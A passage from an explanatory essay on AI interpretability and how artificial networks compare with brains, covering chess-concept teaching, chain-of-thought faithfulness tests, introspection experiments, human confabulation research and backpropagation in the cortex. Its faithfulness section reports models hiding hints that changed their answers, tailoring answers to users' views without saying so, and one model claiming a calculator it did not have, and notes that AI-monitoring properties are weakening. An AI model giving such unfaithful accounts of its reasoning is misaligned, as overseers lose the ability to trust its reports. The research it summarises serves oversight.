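| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on only 36 to 48 positions per player across the three stages. If the stages were of equal size, the gains were five, three, two and one positions. There was no control group that didn't study the solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone or from an easier second set. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

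The players also learned from examples, without being told the idea behind them. A grandmaster might learn to choose the moves AlphaZero would choose without being able to explain why they are good. That would be useful in a game, but it isn't understanding in the sense of being able to state the rule.

Another chess network gives some reason to expect that tracing will be difficult. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use ideas that people don't have, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

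The same difficulty could arise in science. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses computer programs to design quantum physics experiments, and his colleagues imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. They argued that scientists would still not be satisfied, because they would want to understand how it made its predictions. The chess study suggests that people can sometimes learn from such a system. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ideas that they could not teach to another network, so their results provide little evidence about whether people could follow those ideas.

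## Can a model, or a person, report how it reached an answer?

Tracing the computation behind a single answer takes special tools and often fails. It is much easier to ask the model how it reached the answer, just as we ask people to explain their decisions. But an explanation helps us understand a system only if it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers have tested this in both models and people.

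When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced that conversation and found the same two paths as before, neither of which involves carrying a 1.

The model may have learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training data contained many explanations of carrying, so it can produce one regardless of how it computes the sum.

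### Planting a hint

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Nobody can observe that process in full, so researchers often test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

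Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

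Developers later used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer:

faithfulness = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

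Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same design to 12 models with published weights and found 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them, with rates from 40% to 90% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

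The score also depends on the grading method. Young compared an AI judge, which assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint, with a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases and accepted any match.

| Hint | AI judge | Phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
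| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model can easily mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The phrase search counts this as faithful, which probably explains much of the gap in that row. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints were used and how the responses were marked.

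Users may learn even less than these figures suggest. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. It could also reflect brevity, because the final answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need much explanation.

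Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard. They gave 15 models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's political or moral views. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views:

unadmitted tailoring = (share of answers that follow the user's view) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning admits tailoring)

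If half the answers are tailored to the user's view and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers contain unmentioned tailoring. For all 15 models, the reasoning mentioned tailoring less often when the model had to infer the user's view than when the prompt stated it. It also mentioned tailoring less often when the information came from a document retrieved by a tool than when it came from the user's message. Asking the models to name the source of each relevant fact did not reliably fix this.

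Models also give unfaithful reasoning without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that some models gave the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and changed their argument each time to support it. Reasoning models did this less often.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

Written reasoning that leaves out a hint may still help the model reach its answer. A model multiplying two long numbers, for example, can write down partial results and read them back as it writes the next line. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text is unlikely to have produced it. They found that how much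 the answer depended on the text varied widely from task to task.

Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of both accurate and inaccurate accounts in Haiku. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its graph showed that it found this from the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

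The researchers then told the model that a person had worked out the second problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its written steps went from the cosine to the answer, but it had computed the cosine from the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps changed to fit. When they suggested answers to the square root problem, the model still got 8 for the root of 64.

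This fits a pattern that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws from earlier research. Reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to solve the problem, but a model often keeps writing long after its answer is settled. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an example of the latter. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations before it had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint, and their performance matched that of another language model that read the full reasoning.

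*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that a chain of thought was only ever a verbal product generated alongside the model's own reasoning or afterwards. This claim is too strong for hard problems. When researchers disrupted Claude's internal representations of words, it did much better at mathematics if it could write out its working, so the written steps must have carried part of the computation. The same essay cites evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem needs more computation.

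Written reasoning also matters for oversight, because developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

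In all these tests, researchers compare a model's report with what they can infer about its computation. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a more direct test, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

To find the direction for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He then added the difference to the residual stream while the model answered a question:

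new state = old state + strength × (activations for this word − average for other words)

Researchers told the model in the prompt that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to identify the concept and to report the injection before writing anything that gave the concept away. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own output, as any other reader could.

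Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never reported one in 100 trials with no injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A report is therefore fairly good evidence that a concept was injected, but a denial is not good evidence that none was. If Lindsey had injected a concept in half of all trials and the model had reported a fifth of them, 44% of the trials with no report would still have had an injected concept.

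To check whether the injection simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injection did not produce more yes answers. The results depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. The model also added details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

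Later work suggests that this ability depends heavily on training and wording. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injections best when they answered as the assistant character that developers train after pretraining. In *Latent Introspection*, a model answered that there had been no injection, although its activations showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving it accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its measured sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) showed that researchers can train a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) to report injected concepts.

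Noticing one strong, foreign concept is much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation, and these experiments give no evidence that Haiku could have reported how it added 36 and 59.

### What people report about their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of shoppers, and the pair on the far left by 12%. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

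Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible reason from general beliefs about why people choose products. For evidence, they asked people who had not taken part in their experiments to guess what would influence someone in the participants' place. The guesses were much like the participants' own reports.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the standard was unfair, because the effect of position appears only when researchers compare many shoppers, and each shopper made one choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may not have been the immediate cause. If people look at the stockings from left to right and keep switching to the next pair as long as it seems no worse, they will tend to choose a pair on the right. A shopper who says they compared the quality of the fabric would then be telling the truth but leaving out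 the rule that decided their choice.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people in whom the cause of an action was much clearer. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s he and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the side of his view that reaches the left half of the brain, and a snow scene on the side that reaches the right. When the patient picked matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half also controlled his speech, but it had not received the snow scene. When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient replied without hesitation that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

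The explanation was plainly wrong, and the speaking half of the brain had no way of getting the information it needed. The case shows that a person can invent a reason and apparently believe it, but not how often people with intact brains do so. Only a small number of split-brain patients have taken part in these studies, and all of them had a long history of epilepsy before their surgery.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced a similar effect in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when counting those who later said they had suspected something. Many defended the choice they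 had not made. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness, and found that the reasons people gave after a swap were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for real choices.

This doesn't prove that the ordinary explanations were inventions too. Little depended on the choice, and a person who has forgotten which face they picked may describe the one in front of them. People can also do better with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

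Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly good at reporting what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and much worse at reconstructing it later. The evidence on models looks somewhat similar, in that written steps are most reliable when the model is using them to reach the answer.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Both people and language models can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with the cause. Lindsey found something like choice blindness in Opus 4.1. He forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended and made up a reason. The swap alone fooled most of Johansson's participants but not the model,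 though an unrelated word is easier to spot than a similar face.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test on models that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other from the same kind of evidence. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but neither did. Earlier results on this question are mixed, but in this test the models seem to have learned about themselves much as an outsider would.

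Researchers can check a model's report in a way they cannot check a person's. Smith and Miller's objection does not apply to a model, because researchers can run the same model again from the same starting point with one thing changed. A psychologist cannot do this with a shopper, who would remember the earlier visits to the table. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 runs when asked to explain a piece of code. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had evidently caused it.

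Researchers can also compare a model's report with its activations, as they did for the sum. No brain scan records the activity of every neuron while someone explains a choice. But a complete record doesn't guarantee an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The successful checks in Haiku came from changing the activations and observing the effect on the answer.

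Training makes a model's explanations easier to improve but also harder to trust. People learn to give reasons that others will accept, but a developer can adjust all of a model's weights towards explanations that earn high scores. If the people or programs scoring the explanations can't see what caused the model's answer, they may reward an explanation because it sounds right.

Scoring explanations against experiments avoids part of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on explanations that an investigating AI had written after testing changes to the prompt. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On a wider range of behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak AI systems predict what the models would do but misled stronger ones, because the explanations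 made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

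## How alike are artificial networks and brains in structure and learning?

Engineers took several early ideas for neural networks from the study of the brain, but they developed much of what makes today's language models work without drawing on that research. A person and a language model can each give a fluent but wrong account of how they reached an answer, and a shared design may not explain this similarity, even though both contain units called neurons.

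### What engineers borrowed

In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts treated each biological neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Their model had no way to learn, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts their argument that a network of such devices could do simple calculations with true and false statements.

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 how a brain might do so. If one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Later researchers wrote this as

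change in weight = step size × activity of the sending neuron × activity of the receiving neuron

Hebb's rule uses only information available at the connection itself, which makes it plausible for living cells, but it includes no signal of whether the network's answer was right. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron also had adjustable weights, but changed them in response to its mistakes. Seymour Papert later described the networks of that period as built from "mathematically purified neurones" in *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert.

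Engineers took a more specific idea from research on vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells fired when an edge at a certain angle appeared in one place. Others fired when such an edge appeared anywhere in a wider area, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that these cells combined signals from several cells of the first kind. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan, alternating layers that detect a pattern at each position with layers that tolerate small shifts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. Researchers call such networks convolutional, and InceptionV1 and AlexNet are examples.

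### What they worked out for themselves

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus. Several people derived it independently, and it became popular after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer in 2017. They wanted a design that could process all the words of a sentence at once, because that makes good use of the chips that run it. The word "attention" comes from psychology, but the researchers did not copy the attention calculation from a brain circuit.

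Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA, was an early critic of the analogy. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he wrote that the new algorithms seemed to promise a fresh approach to understanding the brain, but that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". In a recorded interview, he also called this type of computing "more brain-like" than an ordinary computer, but warned that nobody could be sure it would prove useful. He was criticizing networks as models of the brain, and a network can be a poor model of the brain and still read handwriting very well.

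The two fields have since moved further apart. In October 2026 the neuroscience site The Transmitter interviewed David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes shared roots and divergent paths, and suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. A day earlier, The Transmitter had published *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), in which Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra writes that the resemblance to the brain is "now mostly conceptual" and that the mechanisms behind recent achievements in AI draw surprisingly little on neuroscience. His analysis of citations suggests that much of what AI still takes from neuroscience is classical concepts,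 while most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools.

Others give neuroscience more credit. One commentary listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argues that citations may understate its influence, because people also carried ideas between the fields. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), whose 27 authors include Sussillo himself, calls neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI. The paper also asks for more investment in research that joins the two fields, so its authors had a reason to emphasize neuroscience's contribution.

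The dispute is about where artificial networks came from, which is little evidence of whether they work like brains now. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, argues that transformers may be useful models of the brain regardless of their origin, because no other computational model handles language and reasoning as well as they do. He concedes that this is a minority view, and quotes two researchers who say that few neurobiologists treat the transformer as a template for how the brain computes.

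### One cell and one unit

The design of an artificial unit reflects what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

A biological neuron receives thousands of inputs, spread over branches called dendrites. It sends out spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly equal size, so it can convey information only by when and how often it fires. People who compare brains with artificial networks often treat an activation as a firing rate, which leaves out the timing. Chemicals such as dopamine also change how large groups of cells respond. Brain cells come in many types. In a 2023 atlas of the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted the cells into 461 clusters and more than 3,000 subclusters. The MLP neurons of a typical transformer all apply the same function and differ only in their weights.

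Dendrites do some of a neuron's computing. A single dendritic branch of a human neuron seems able to compute the function "exactly one input is on", which no single perceptron can. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, describes electrical pulses in dendrites that are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink when it is stronger. If each of two inputs contributes 1 and the threshold is 1, the branch responds strongly when one input is on and weakly when both are. A standard artificial unit can't do this because its output, max(0, z), never falls as z rises. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* discusses simulated human cells in which a dendrite responds to either of two input pathways but not to both together, while the cell body responds to one or both.

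Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much more complex a biological neuron is than an artificial one by looking for the smallest artificial network that could imitate a biological neuron. They began with a very simple model of a biological neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One artificial unit could predict the model's spikes to the millisecond from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

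They then used artificial networks to try to imitate a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex, including its full tree of dendrites. Ordinary, fully connected networks failed. A network designed for sequences succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. The final version of the study, published in 2021, gives a range of five to eight layers.

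Most of this complexity comes from one type of receptor, called NMDA. The current that an NMDA receptor lets through depends on the voltage around it, so an input has more effect when its neighbours on the same branch are active too. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it, as ELSC's *Paper of the month September 2021* (2021) explains. (ELSC is the brain research centre where the three work.)

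The result is overstated when people quote it, as they often do, as "one brain cell equals a deep network", because the cell was a simulation and the number of layers depends on what the layers contain. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial unit whose components follow the general principles of a cortical cell. This unit matched the same kind of simulated cell with a few thousand parameters, whereas the earlier type of network had needed millions. Many of the five to eight layers may therefore have been needed only because the earlier network's components were poorly suited to modelling a cell.

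### Counting the parts

Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009 that an adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Yong Tang and colleagues estimated in 2001 that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient artificial network to compare with the brain because Meta published so much about it.

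| | Human brain | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion, including about 16 billion in the cortex | 6.7 million in the MLP layers |
| Connections | 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex | 405 billion parameters |
| Energy used while learning | 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years | about 21,600 megawatt-hours |
| Language taken in | under 100 million words by age 13 | about 11 trillion words |

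On these figures, the neocortex has about 400 times as many synapses as Llama has parameters. The ratio is smaller for the largest models, but it isn't clear what the ratio means for a model of any size, because a synapse and a parameter are different things.

In one respect, a parameter holds more than a synapse. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that synapses in part of a rat's brain came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits each, while Meta released Llama's parameters at 16 bits each. But a synapse does more than scale a signal. It often fails to release its chemical when a spike arrives, its strength rises or falls briefly after use, and its effect depends on its location and its neighbours' activity. It also stores information about which two cells are connected, out of billions of possibilities, whereas Llama's designers fixed the wiring before training.

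A network can also use one parameter in many places. A convolutional network might detect a small pattern by applying a filter of 3 × 3 weights at each of the 224 × 224 positions in an image. That takes nine parameters but about 450,000 connections. A brain can't reuse one synapse across the visual field, so it would need separate synapses for each position.

The work on single cells shows how much these choices can change a count. If every neuron in the human cortex were as complex as the simulated rat cell, the cortex would equal 80,000 trillion parameters at 5 million per cell, or 80 trillion at 5,000 per cell. Both figures describe the same cells doing the same thing, so claims that a model has reached some percentage of the size of a brain don't mean much.

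### Energy and words

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing the energy that a brain and an artificial network use for one task is fairer than the common comparison with an entire data centre, which serves millions of people.

The brain uses far less energy to learn than a large language model does. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of chip time on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21,600 megawatt-hours before cooling. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly a six-thousandth as much. But anyone can copy the trained model, so its training energy can be divided among many users, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Once the model has more than about 6,000 users, each user's share is less than the energy one brain uses in those 20 years.

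A model can use less energy than a brain to answer a question. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That would run a brain for 43 seconds, which is less time than most people need to write a paragraph. Models that reason at length or work for hours as agents use much more.

The gap in language data is harder to dismiss. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

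Children also learn from what they see and do. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as there was in the text used to train the largest language models of 2024. Much of that visual data is repetitive, though, and blind children learn to speak, so sight alone is unlikely to account for the difference. Evolution also gives a child a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits, far too few to list the strengths of 164 trillion synapses, so it must mostly supply rules for wiring and learning. Those rules seem to be very good, but engineers don't know what they are.

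### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

When a person learns to play the piano, some process has to determine which synapses change and whether each gets stronger or weaker. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks, but for decades most neuroscientists doubted that the brain could use the same method.

One reason appears in the earlier example of two weights in a row, where h = w1·x and the prediction is w2·h. The gradient for w1 was error × w2 × x, so adjusting the first connection correctly requires the strength of the second. A program can look up that value, but synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running backwards with the same strength, and would have to keep the two equal as w2 changed.

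The other reason is timing. An artificial network first computes its answer, then stops and sends the error back through the same units, whose activations are held in memory. A brain receives new input all the time, so its cells would have to carry the error without mixing it up with the signals they are already processing. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that researchers have long thought such separate phases biologically implausible.

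### Three ways around the problem

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. They used fixed random strengths instead, a method they called feedback alignment. In the two-weight example, with x = 2, w1 = 1, w2 = 3 and a target of 10, the error is −4 and the true gradient for w1 is −24. If the backward connection has a strength of −1 instead of 3, the signal for w1 is −4 × −1 × 2 = 8, so w1 falls when it should rise, and the prediction gets worse.

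Once w1 drops below zero, however, h is negative too, and the normal rule for w2 starts to lower it. If the steps are small, the network settles at w1 ≈ −3.18 and w2 ≈ −1.57, and predicts 10. The forward weight now has the same sign as the backward one, which makes the backward signal useful. The method does less well on hard problems. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it was much worse than backpropagation at classifying a large and varied set of photographs.

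Predictive coding is an older theory of how the cortex works, in which each area predicts the activity of another and cells that detect a mismatch pass on the error. The activity then settles into a state that reduces the errors, and the synapses change to make them smaller next time. Max, Jaras and colleagues explain in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) that once the activity has settled, errors spread through such a network in the same pattern as in backpropagation. The weight changes differ slightly from those in backpropagation unless the activity stays close to what a single forward pass would have produced.

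Max and colleagues also simulate a circuit of their own. It has one population of cells for representations and another for errors, and both run continuously, without phases. The learning rule resembles Hebb's, but it multiplies the sending cell's activity by an error signal, carried by a voltage difference in the receiving cell. They took the pattern of connections between areas from measurements of the macaque visual cortex.

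A third approach puts the errors in the dendrites. A cortical cell receives signals from the senses mostly near its body and feedback mostly on its far branches, so the two kinds of signal could stay separate even when they arrive at the same time. Max and colleagues report that the earlier models of this kind that they tested did not scale beyond two brain areas. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, a 2025 study, describes a different version that adjusted synapses across several layers. These simulations make it hard to argue that a brain could not do anything like backpropagation, but they can't show that it does.

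### Teaching signals in mice

Backpropagation gives each unit its own learning signal, whereas many learning signals in the brain, such as a burst of dopamine, go to large groups of cells at once. Individual signals are hard to look for in the brain because nobody knows which way a given cell should change for an animal to do better. The best experimental evidence on this question so far comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT.

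Francioni and colleagues avoided this by choosing which neurons would control the task. They connected the activity of two sets of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern turned towards a target angle when the first set was more active than the second, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached that angle. The mice learned this within a week, according to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, which reports the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026.

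Throughout, the researchers compared activity in each cell's far dendrites with activity near the cell body. When the pattern moved towards the target, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the first set of cells and relatively weak in the second, and this reversed when the pattern moved away. All six mice showed the effect. A general signal of success would have affected both sets alike. When the researchers activated other cells that inhibit these dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

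This is good evidence that cells in the cortex can receive individual feedback, which many neuroscientists had doubted, but weaker evidence for backpropagation. The signals followed changes in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint, and a classifier using those from the dendrites could tell successful attempts from failures 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. In their 2025 preprint, Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals drive learning at the synapses and how far they are part of the brain's ongoing computation. The experiment also linked the chosen cells directly to the screen, so it doesn't test whether a brain can pass credit back through a long chain of cells, the ability that makes backpropagation so powerful.

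### Learning that stops

A brain changes its synapses throughout life, while it is in use. Developers normally train a language model, test it and then freeze its weights. The model can still pick up a new word or rule from its prompt, but this knowledge exists only in its activations and is lost when the conversation ends, unless a program saves notes and adds them to a later prompt.

Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after training. New training can overwrite old knowledge, because the same weights serve many purposes. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a small network that had learned the sums involving 1 lost most of them soon after it started training on sums involving 2. Safety test results also apply only to the weights tested, so a model that kept changing would need continual testing.

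Some artificial networks, unusually, continue to learn after their initial training. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it retrains its autocomplete model several times a day, using the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues let a model continue training on the problem it was trying to solve, and it found better solutions to some problems in mathematics and programming than anyone had before. Neither is much like a person's lifelong learning, because Cursor trains new versions in batches and then distributes them, and Yuksekgonul's model was specialising in a single problem.

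### What people infer from the word "neural"

The word "neural" encourages people to expect human motives as well as human ways of learning. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution built fairly fixed rules into the steering part, and these determine what the rest of the brain learns from and when. The design of artificial networks draws on the learning part. A language model has no hypothalamus, and the closest equivalent is the loss and the scores that its developers choose. But it learns from text written by people who feel hunger and fear, so it can imitate their behaviour without having the system that produces it in them.

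A model might still have aims. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI grown through training would steer towards something people would find weird and pointless. The argument relies on an analogy with evolution, which has its own problems, but it too gives no reason to expect human drives. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which do not assume that the subject thinks like an adult human.

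| Inference | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|
| "It learns like a child." | Very little. Both change their connections through experience, and a brain may use individual error signals. But a language model needs over 100,000 times as many words and usually stops learning before anyone uses it. |
| "It is as unknowable as a mind." | Not this. Both are hard to follow, but researchers can read every weight in a network, pause it, copy it and rerun it with one change. They can't do this with a brain. |
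| "It will have our drives." | Not this. Ours depend on circuits that engineers did not copy. What a trained model will pursue is a separate question, and the brain is a poor guide to it. |
| "Its neurons are too simple for real intelligence." | Not this either. Several layers of simple units can imitate a complex cell, so simple parts do not set an obvious limit on the whole. |

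## Do trained networks come to work like brains?

Artificial networks and brains differ in their parts and in how they learn, but often have to solve the same problems, such as recognising a dog from an unfamiliar angle. If a problem has only a few good solutions, training might lead a network to one that evolution also produced. Neuroscientists test this idea by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to an animal or person, then comparing the network's activations with recordings from the brain.

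### Measuring brain predictivity

Brain predictivity is how well a network's activations predict recorded brain activity. Researchers don't expect any one unit to match a given biological neuron, so they look for the weighted sum of units that comes closest:

predicted response = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ...

Here a1 and a2 are activations, and a program fits w1 and w2 to the recordings. The network's own weights don't change.

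Suppose a network has two units, and an electrode records one neuron in a monkey. A picture that produces the activations (1, 0) makes the neuron fire 10 times a second, and a picture that produces (0, 1) makes it fire 4 times. A linear map fitted to these responses has weights 10 and 4, so for a new picture with activations (2, 1) it predicts 2 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 24 firings a second. If the neuron fires 23 times, that is evidence that the network's activations can predict its responses, but if it fires 7 times, the earlier fit was uninformative.

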